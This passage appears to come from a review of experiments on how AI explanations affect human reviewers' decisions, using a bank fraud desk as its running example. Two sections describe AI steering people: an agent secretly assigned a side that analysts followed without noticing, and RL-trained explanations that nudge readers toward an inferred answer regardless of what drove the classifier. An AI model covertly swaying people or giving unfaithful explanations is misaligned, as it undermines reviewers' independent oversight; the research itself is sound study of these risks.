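Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation has to match the task. An LSAT question is a short written argument, so a student can reread it alongside the rationale. A puzzle is a grid of shapes, so a student has to translate the rationale into positions and patterns before checking it. By this reasoning, a fraud analyst should be able to check a rationale that cites a login record more easily than a radiologist could check one that describes a faint shadow on a scan.

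The instructions to the language models may matter just as much. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option, but asked Claude to explain only the option it had chosen. Comments on every option give students information they can use to reject the classifier's answer. The models also differed, and the researchers had to tell Claude how many shapes some puzzles contained because it miscounted them.

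The two models' probabilities were not comparable either. DCNet often spread its probabilities over several options, which can warn a student that the answer is uncertain, whereas ChatGPT-5 often reported very high confidence in wrong answers. Nobody had calibrated either set, so the poor result from showing probabilities on the LSAT is weak evidence against showing a reviewer well-calibrated ones.

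Cohen and colleagues also calculated the results of using a rule to divide the puzzle decisions between DCNet and the students who saw its probabilities. The rule accepted DCNet's answer if its top two probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the student's. This would have given an agreement rate of 95.0%, a recovery rate of 31.2% and a joint accuracy of 69.5%. They chose the 10-point threshold before looking at the students' performance, but they applied the rule to existing answers and didn't test it on new people. A rule like this would also take some final decisions away from the reviewer, unless the bank used it only to mark cases that need a closer look.

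### More agreement without better decisions

The most realistic test of rationales so far involved people who screen early-stage innovations. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a rationale. Both groups that saw recommendations made better decisions than those who worked alone. Adding the rationale made evaluators follow the recommendation more often but did not improve their decisions.

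That result does not show that rationales made decisions worse, although Lane and colleagues saw signs that they led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. The extra agreement was concentrated on subjective criteria, where it was hardest to check. An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), found that evaluators followed recommendations on these criteria 12 percentage points more often when they came with rationales.

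An experiment summarised by ScienceToStartup varied how persuasive the rationales were. The rationales did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone, however persuasive they were. They increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions, and the more persuasive ones may have made it harder to tell the two apart.

Labelling news is even more subjective. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 online workers to label news snippets as left, centre or right. The workers then saw a label from GPT-4 with either a one-sentence explanation or a three-point one, and could change their answer. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label matched the publisher's usual leaning. The odds of switching were about three times as high with the longer explanation. If 20% switched after the one-sentence explanation, tripling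 the odds would mean about 43% switching after the three-point one.

This study can't show overreliance in the strict sense, because a publisher's leaning is only a rough guide to the leaning of a single snippet. One trained annotator agreed with it on 90% of the snippets and another on 82%. The study also had no group that saw labels without explanations. Wang and colleagues generated the short and long explanations in separate requests, and GPT-4 gave a different label with the longer explanation for 8 of the 60 snippets. A platform that prompts its moderation model for longer explanations should therefore also check whether the labels have changed.

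Reviewers can also repeat a model's rationale when they explain their own decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent on questions that had two defensible answers. The agent favoured one answer, chosen by coin flip. They followed the agent on 86% of analytical choices, and 77% of the analysts repeated its arguments when justifying their decisions. Only 15% mentioned the agent. Following it was not an error, since both answers were defensible, and the agent did much more than write rationales. But if analysts at a bank behave similarly, their well-argued reasons for upholding flags are poor evidence that they reached those decisions independently.

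### Training explanations on people's decisions

If rationales persuade people without making them more accurate, one remedy is to train the language model to improve people's accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried this on the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a short online post.

A group of 2,452 volunteers first made 21,263 judgements about posts, each shown with an explanation by a leading language model. Only 51.3% of the judgements were correct, barely better than chance. The explanations listed features to look for but never stated an answer, in order to direct the reader's attention without making the decision.

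From these judgements, Shu and colleagues trained a simulator that takes a post and an explanation and predicts how readers will answer. They then had a language model, Qwen 3.6, write eight explanations for each new post, and used reinforcement learning to make the higher-scoring kind more likely. The reward for an explanation was

reward = log q

where *q* is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a reader gives the correct answer. Because of the logarithm, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 earns more (0.18) than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 (0.12), so training puts more weight on posts that readers tend to get wrong. Small penalties discouraged long explanations and large departures from the original model.

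In a new experiment with 1,277 people, accuracy was 50.2% with no explanation, 51.2% with explanations from the untrained model and 63.8% with those from the newly trained model. None of the alternatives exceeded 55.2%, including a model trained on 18,891 human preferences between explanations. On a second task, guessing a US politician's party from a speech, accuracy was 61.7% with the new method and 51.2% with a model that had only been given instructions and examples.

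One AI-written post contained the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation could accurately point out either its neatly balanced emotions, which suggest an AI author, or its informal wording, which suggests a person. In training, the model learned to point out the features that lead readers to the right answer. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of its explanations pointed to features that suggest AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

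The explanations therefore contain an unstated recommendation. The reward uses the true answer during training, but afterwards the model can only steer readers towards the answer it infers from the post. If that answer is wrong, the explanation will probably mislead them. The reward can rise because readers follow correct hints more often, even if they also become worse at resisting wrong ones, and the overall accuracy of 63.8% doesn't show whether they did. Because these readers saw no label, the experiment also doesn't show how the explanations would affect someone deciding whether to overrule a flag.

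The reward also does not depend on whether the rationale is faithful to the classifier. A bank that used this method on past payments might get rationales that stress the new device when a payment looks fraudulent and the cardholder's travel history when it looks legitimate, regardless of what affected the classifier's score. Its analysts might make better decisions but still be misinformed about why the classifier gave a payment its score.

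## Do reviewers decide better when they are shown explanations?

People make clearly better decisions with a classifier and an explanation than with no help, but only slightly better ones than with the classifier's output alone. Both results come from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis that pools the findings of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used classification tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or whether a borrower will repay.

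Haag included only studies that compared separate groups, because people who work first with explanations and then without them may carry over what they learned. Haag also excluded studies that asked participants to predict the classifier's decision instead of making their own.

### The average effect

A gain of five percentage points may be large in a task where everyone performs alike and trivial in one where scores vary widely. Haag therefore expressed each result as a standardised mean difference (SMD):

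SMD = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy without them) ÷ standard deviation of accuracy between participants

A small correction prevents overestimates of the effect in studies with few participants. If the accuracy of a bank's analysts has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.5 means that explanations raise their average accuracy by 5 points, for example from 80% to 85%. The last column of the table shows Haag's results converted in this way.

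| Comparison | SMD | 95% confidence interval | Change for these analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | +5.2 points |
| Classifier with explanation, against its output alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | +0.9 points |
| Same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | +0.5 points |
| Same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | +2.8 points |
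| Same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | +1.1 points |
| Same, similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | +0.7 points |
| Same, counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | −0.2 points |

The 0.52 in the first row is the combined effect of the classifier and the explanation. Most of it comes from the classifier, so a supplier who quotes it as the benefit of explanations is overstating that benefit. The other rows come closer to isolating the effect of the explanation, but some of the groups without explanations also saw the classifier's confidence.

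Feature attributions are the only type with a statistically significant gain, but they may not be the best type. The intervals for the other two are wide enough to include the same gain, and a direct test found no significant difference between the types (p = 0.49).

The quality of the studies mattered more. Haag rated each one's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials, which covers, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups properly, dropped participants or reported results selectively. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits from explanations. Without the four high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). This pattern did not appear in the comparison with no help at all, so the benefit of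 having a classifier does not seem to come from poor methods.

Results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from Haag's figures, treating all 68 experimental conditions as equally informative, suggests that most of the true effects lie between about −0.35 and 0.5. Excluding five outlying results narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.3. For the analysts in the example, this narrower range would mean anything from losing 1 point of accuracy to gaining 3.

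### When "no significant effect" means no effect

An earlier meta-analysis seemed to give a different answer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found no effect of explanations compared with predictions alone. However, Haag points out that its estimate was similarly small and based on only nine articles. The newer analysis has more data, and its estimate is just precise enough to exclude zero.

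Small effects need very large experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study with two equal groups needs roughly

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ SMD²

Detecting an effect of 0.52 takes 58 people per group, while an effect of 0.09 takes about 1,940 and one of 0.05 about 6,300. Haag's analysis had 7,706 participants in total for its comparison of support with and without explanations. A study with 100 people per group has a margin of error of about ±0.28, so even if it finds no difference, explanations could have raised or lowered the accuracy of the analysts in the example by nearly 3 points.

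To show that explanations have no worthwhile effect, a researcher has to name the smallest gain worth having and check that the whole confidence interval falls below it. Suppose the bank would buy explanation software only for a gain of at least 2 points, an SMD of 0.2. The interval for the studies at low risk of bias ends at 0.14, so they rule out an average gain of that size, at least for people and tasks like those in the experiments. The intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals end at 0.27 and 0.21, so although the research has found no effect for these two types of explanation, it has not ruled out a worthwhile one.

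### Gains and losses that cancel

Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether explanations made reviewers more careful or just more willing to agree with the classifier. Suppose that without explanations, reviewers accept 90% of a classifier's correct outputs and correct 40% of its errors. With explanations, they trust the classifier more, so they accept 95% of its correct outputs but correct only 20% of its errors. The formula for joint accuracy gives the following results.

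| Classifier's accuracy | Joint accuracy without explanations | Joint accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 60% | 70.0% | 65.0% |

The reviewers behave the same way in every row. In an experiment, the researchers usually decide how many wrong outputs to include, so the same change in behaviour could be reported as a benefit, no effect or harm. At 80%, where there seems to be no effect, the reviewers correct half as many errors as before.

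Haag pooled only overall accuracy and could not test whether the classifier's accuracy explained the differences between studies, because too few studies reported the necessary details or varied enough. The average of 0.09 is therefore compatible with a fall in the recovery rate.

### The better of the two

Haag's comparison with unaided people is also a lenient test, because a bank could let the classifier decide alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. According to its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, the preregistered analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and the combinations did significantly worse on average.

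The two meta-analyses are consistent. Suppose an analyst alone is right 70% of the time, a classifier alone 90%, and the two together 85%. The pair is then 15 percentage points more accurate than the analyst alone but 5 points less accurate than the classifier alone.

Combinations of people and AI tended to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content. Reviewing is a decision task, and the classifier is often more accurate than the reviewer on the information they share. All the experiments predate mid-2023, and better classifiers since then have probably made the test harder to pass. But many experiments give the person and the AI the same information, whereas a real analyst may also be able to read call notes or phone the cardholder.

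### Experiments with volunteers

The results of several well-known studies behind these averages differ in more than the size of the effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answered law-school questions. Some worked alone, some saw the classifier's answer and its confidence, and others also saw highlighted words, chosen by LIME or by an expert.

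*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highlighting made people more willing to accept the advice but not more accurate. Haag's appendix summarises the study as finding an improvement, but it also reports that acceptance rose. A general rise in acceptance produces the pattern in the table above.

Explanations do not always change how often people accept a classifier's predictions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict incomes and whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Participants were more accurate when they saw the classifier's prediction, but adding an anchor, the kind of if-then rule described earlier, did not significantly improve their accuracy further. According to Haag's summary, participants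 already followed the classifier more often when it was right, and the rules did not change this. Alufaisan and colleagues suspected that the screen held too much information.

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked people to judge whether social media comments were toxic. They tested highlighting all the text the classifier labelled toxic, only the worst passage, or only individual words. According to Haag's summary, people did slightly worse with the classifier than without it, whether or not they saw highlighting. Highlighting also made them miss more toxic comments.

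Carton and colleagues attribute this to people engaging less with the task. Highlighting may also mislead moderators when the classifier misses something, such as a sarcastic insult. The insult stays unmarked, so a moderator who scans for coloured words has no reason to stop at it. The risk is smaller for moderators who see only flagged posts, because they never see the posts the classifier missed.

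In an investment game by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), players decided whether to lend to a borrower. Seeing LIME weights with a prediction changed how important they considered each of the borrower's characteristics. Haag reports that this sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions and do worse than players who saw only the prediction.

The more encouraging studies often used examples. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, described earlier, similar plates helped people more than either ingredient lists or the classifier's answer alone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found examples more effective than heatmaps when people classified photographs of objects and dogs, although explanations did not improve accuracy consistently and sometimes lowered it. In a study of wild bees by Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), example photographs helped people name the species, especially on difficult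 images, but also made them follow the classifier too readily.

People can learn something about bees from a labelled photograph of a bee, but they learn only about the classifier from a heatmap. This difference could explain the pattern, but the pooled SMD for examples, 0.07, is too uncertain to confirm it. Haag proposes that explanations help when their form fits the task, much as Cohen and colleagues suggested for written rationales. The meta-analysis did not measure fit, so this remains a hypothesis, and it is easy to apply after the results are known.

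### Explanations about fairness

Daish and colleagues tested explanations with a different purpose, which was to show people how biased an AI was. Forty-eight American volunteers, half black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women, decided whether to grant parole to defendants from a real dataset. The researchers had altered the defendants' profiles so that race and sex had no connection with criminal history or reoffending. Each volunteer decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing the size and direction of the AI's bias and how much each feature contributed to it.

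The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts. The advice was right exactly half the time and the numbers in the charts were random, so neither could help participants judge a case. This kept any bias in a real model out of the experiment, but it also meant the researchers could not test whether an accurate chart would help people catch errors.

| | No advice | Advice | Advice and chart |
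|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Share of parole denials that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance from an unbiased person | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

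Accuracy hardly changed, while the gap between the races shrank by more than half. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the fifth row, which is not from their paper, suggests another explanation. They measured each person's gap as an absolute difference, so chance errors in either direction count as bias, and chance has more influence when there are fewer decisions. The observed gaps are no larger than the average gap for someone who treats both races identically and is right 60% of the time, which is about 27 points after eight decisions and 14 after 32.

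Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers of questions would not affect the results, but the calculation above suggests otherwise. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition could settle this.

The rise in correct denials has a similar weakness. The 45.3% is an average of individual percentages, which is unstable with eight decisions because a person who denied parole only once scores either 0% or 100%. It can't be the share of all denials that were correct, because half of the candidates had reoffended. If most denials had been wrong, overall accuracy would have been below 50%, but it was 60%.

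The recommendations were right half the time. Participants followed 58.9% of them without the chart and 56.6% with it, which is not a significant difference. With the chart, the agreement rate fell from 68% to 66% and the recovery rate rose from 51% to 53%. The charts made the tool significantly harder to use. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

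### Doctors and security analysts

There is little evidence that reviewers are better than volunteers at using good explanations or rejecting bad ones, even though they usually know far more about their cases. Haag's analysis includes two studies by Gombolay, Silva and colleagues (2024) on diagnosing neurological disorders, one with members of the public and one with medical participants. The studies tested explanations based on counterfactuals, similar cases and feature importance, and none consistently improved accuracy. More experienced participants, and those who found the system easier to understand, seemed to do worse.

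Skilled people also did worse with an older kind of medical software, computer-aided detection. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without it. The six most skilled readers missed significantly more of the difficult cancers when they used the software, though six is a small sample.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment comparing ways of giving doctors AI advice, but did not test explanations as such. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, they gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give. A panel of five experts had rated every possible choice in advance. The AI compared each patient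 with similar earlier patients and ranked treatments by estimated risk of death.

In records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations had looked better overall than the treatments doctors gave, but it performed significantly worse in some kinds of complex cases. The experiment used complex cases, so the AI's advice was often poor.

| What the physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
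|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. With the single recommendation, the odds of an optimal choice were 1.69 times as high as without advice (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58), but the p-value was 0.077, presumably because it allows for several comparisons. The data therefore don't rule out a large benefit, and a bigger trial could well confirm one. The single recommendation did significantly better than the list of options to avoid.

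Doctors who saw options to consider chose a listed one about as often when the advice was poor as when it was good. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect doctors from bad advice by leaving them to reason for themselves. Doctors who saw a single recommendation also followed it too often, but many improved on poor advice by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as slightly less fluid. They chose neighbouring treatments in 38.8% of cases with poor advice and 21.3% of cases with good advice. Without advice, the pattern was reversed, at 25.5% and 48.7%.

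The researchers think a single recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider the patient, whereas lists distracted them from the case. Only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder, five of whom had seen the single recommendation. The result may not apply well to a classifier with two labels. A doctor given bad advice can choose an option one step away from it, but a fraud analyst who has to uphold or lift a flag has no option in between unless the bank also allows a temporary hold or a call to the cardholder.

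Security analysts do work closer to that of a fraud desk. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as possible attempts to steal passwords. Analysts using the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono says the agent's explanations and its ordering of the queue contributed significantly to efficiency.

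These gains are much larger than any in the meta-analyses, but the main comparison is between analysts with and without the whole product, so it corresponds to the first row of Haag's results, not the second. Microsoft also ran the trial on its own software. Still, the efficiency result suggests that an explanation could save time by showing an analyst where to look, even if the verdict stays the same. Most experiments do not measure this benefit, and Haag's analysis leaves out decision time.

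### Experts who followed an AI agent

In all these experiments, the researchers scored people's decisions against known outcomes, correct labels or expert ratings. Many professional decisions have no single right answer, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on decisions of that kind. In this study, by Herdağdelen and colleagues, analysts followed an AI agent on 86% of analytical choices, although a coin flip had decided which side the agent took.

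The 50 analysts spent about an hour estimating whether an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it. Their analysis involved four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity. The agent had hidden instructions to favour a particular option for each choice, but also to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly supported a different one. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, no participant suspected that anyone had assigned the agent's views.

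In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Among analysts who did have a view that the agent contradicted, 60% switched to the agent's side.

Assigning the agent a side on the final recommendation moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). This non-significant result is also easy to misread as evidence that the analysts made the most important decision themselves, when the four earlier choices had largely settled it. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent had taken on those choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

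The experiment shows how much the agent influenced participants, but not how much of that influence came from its arguments, because every participant worked with an agent that argued for its side and no group saw a bare recommendation. The instructions to favour one side may also have made the agent more insistent than usual. KIberblick notes that the participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject, that almost a third had at most two years' experience of such work, and that the researchers registered their plan after 17 people had started. In a check without assigned sides, however, the agent still showed a preference, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs.

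More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their choices accurately, but their accounts left out the agent's part in them. The Transmitter reports something similar about estate agents. A manipulated asking price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed students', but the estate agents mostly denied it, while the students admitted it.

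Asking a bank's analysts whether explanations influence them is therefore unlikely to give a reliable answer. The bank could instead take closed cases with known outcomes and randomly assign analysts to see either the classifier's decision alone or the decision with an explanation. If the cases include enough of the classifier's errors, comparing the two groups would show how explanations affect the agreement rate and the recovery rate.

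## Which ways of presenting a decision help reviewers catch errors?

Reviewers who accept a wrong flag may have reasonably judged that checking it was not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against the benefit of getting the answer right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, say that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. The two accounts are compatible, because an explanation that helps people verify an answer also reduces the effort of checking it.

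Suppose one flag in five is wrong, calling the cardholder reveals half of the wrong flags, and each wrongly blocked payment costs the bank £40. A call saves the bank an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × £40 = £4, so it is worth making only if it takes less than £4 of the analyst's time. If one flag in a hundred were wrong, a call would save an average of 20p.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, usually with 80% accuracy, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

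The highlighted route reduced overreliance on large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which took much more effort to solve unaided, but not on small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") were harder to follow and worked no better than the suggestion alone. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

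Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, they could give up part of their pay to get an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for written directions.

These results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. But the explanations were close to ideal, because every mistake was visible as a path crossing a wall. An attribution for a card payment has no comparable visible sign of a mistake.

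### What makes an answer verifiable

Fok and Weld contrast two tasks in which the AI highlights text. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but can't tell whether a film review is positive from highlighted praise alone, because the critic may love the special effects and still criticize the film overall.

They also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation. In the five where people could, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on fraud detection, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but showing the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation had the same effect.

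The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They classed written rationales for logic questions as not letting people verify the answer, whereas Cohen and colleagues suggest that rationales helped on their LSAT questions because students could check them against the text.

Verification can also work in only one direction. If the cardholder answers the phone and confirms a payment, the analyst can lift the flag, but an unanswered call doesn't show whether the payment was fraudulent. Some outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, can't be verified when the decision is made.

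A reviewer who spots an error may still not know the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people using an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether it is right, and they label the images it gets wrong themselves. The person who labels 80% of images correctly unaided reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the classifier, and the person who labels 50% correctly reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. A fraud analyst choosing between two labels has an easier task, because rejecting a wrong flag gives the right answer.

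### Forcing steps

Attempts to improve reliance have a mixed record. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted seven with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the studies used novices.

One approach is a forcing step, which makes it harder to accept an output without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three. Participants either answered alone before they saw the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Its mistakes came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so participants could catch them by looking carefully at the photograph.

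| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Same, with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing steps more than tripled the recovery rate, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed because, judging from the figures, the agreement rate fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly.

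Participants found the designs with forcing steps more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse, so a bank that picked the most popular screen might choose badly. On the full task, including the replacement, forcing steps significantly improved recovery only for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

Reviewers who answer first may also cling to their answer, as the radiologists reading knee scans did with their wrong diagnoses. A bank could limit the delay by requiring a first answer only for flags just above the threshold, which are the most likely to be wrong if the score is calibrated.

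### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes moving away from recommendations and towards evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against each possible decision and leaves the conclusion to the person. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for making decisions at scale.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system with a measure called weight of evidence. For a possible decision *h* and a feature value *x*, it is

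weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose 40% of fraudulent payments come from a new device, compared with 10% of legitimate ones. A new device then counts log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39 towards "fraud" and −1.39 towards "legitimate". With only two labels, the evidence for one is the evidence for the other with the signs reversed, so the design is less useful to a fraud analyst than to a doctor comparing several diagnoses.

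Le and colleagues asked 302 online participants whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the 12 houses. The last column gives the Brier score, which here is lower (better) when participants are confident in right answers and doubtful about wrong ones.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Brier score |
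|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence for it | 82% | 74% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 59% | 54% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three prices, prediction hidden | 76% | 53% | 0.27 |

Compared with the first group, people who saw evidence for every price agreed with wrong predictions 21 percentage points less often and with right ones 7 points less often. That is a net benefit when half of the predictions are wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, seeing the evidence would leave them with fewer right prices overall, even if they corrected every wrong prediction they rejected.

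The evidence itself can also mislead. For one house, it pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone in a follow-up study chose medium, although the correct answer was high.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no gain in accuracy. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with simulated advice that was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9. Le and colleagues had found no difference in time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

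Benk and Miller see a different benefit. With a recommendation, people needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, whereas those who explored evidence kept roughly the same standard as people without AI. They measured this standard as

c = −½ · [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

where Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means no leaning towards either answer. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it was not obviously harmful. The baseline was 1.16, a strong leaning towards "no theme", and recommendations lowered it by 0.19 to 0.34, which is closer to neutral. At a fraud desk, the best standard depends on how costly a missed fraud is compared with a wrongly blocked payment.

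### Source evidence without the AI's conclusion

Another option is to show reviewers the source material an AI gathered but hide its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online raters whether AI-written sentences were accurate (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output.

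The results below cover the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of these. The columns correspond to the agreement and recovery rates, although some groups never saw the verdict.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
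| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so raters could judge them separately from the AI's reasoning. This may have made the quotations useful even when the AI's verdict was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no difference.

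Other experiments also give reason for caution about written reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased overreliance in tutoring decisions, whereas highlighting text did not. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis changed neither accuracy nor reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending.

Jain and colleagues then let the AI classify the sentences it was confident about and gave people the rest. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the quotations. Both results with raters use the majority vote of several raters per sentence. With one rater per sentence, overall accuracy would be about 89.8%, based on the reported individual accuracy of 75.1% on the sentences given to people.

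By a later round, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained practice. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A bank that tests a screen on new analysts should therefore test it again once they have experience.

Evidence can help only if reviewers read it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants checked factual claims with an AI's verdict and two source documents one click away. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10–28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources. Written explanations reduced this checking. Of participants without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those with one. But explanations did not significantly change how often people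 relied on the AI. Every group had the documents, so the study can't show how much they improved decisions.

The documents themselves were also persuasive. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was reliable.

Hiding the classifier's decision is difficult at a fraud desk. If an analyst's queue contains only flagged payments, the analyst knows the decision before opening the case. The bank could mix in payments that passed, but analysts would then spend time on cases that probably need no review.

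### Displayed uncertainty

A calibrated probability can direct a reviewer's effort to doubtful cases, and people respond to such numbers. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below.

However, Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. The participants were therefore responding to a number that was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. A bank that displays an uncalibrated score could draw its analysts' attention to the wrong cases.

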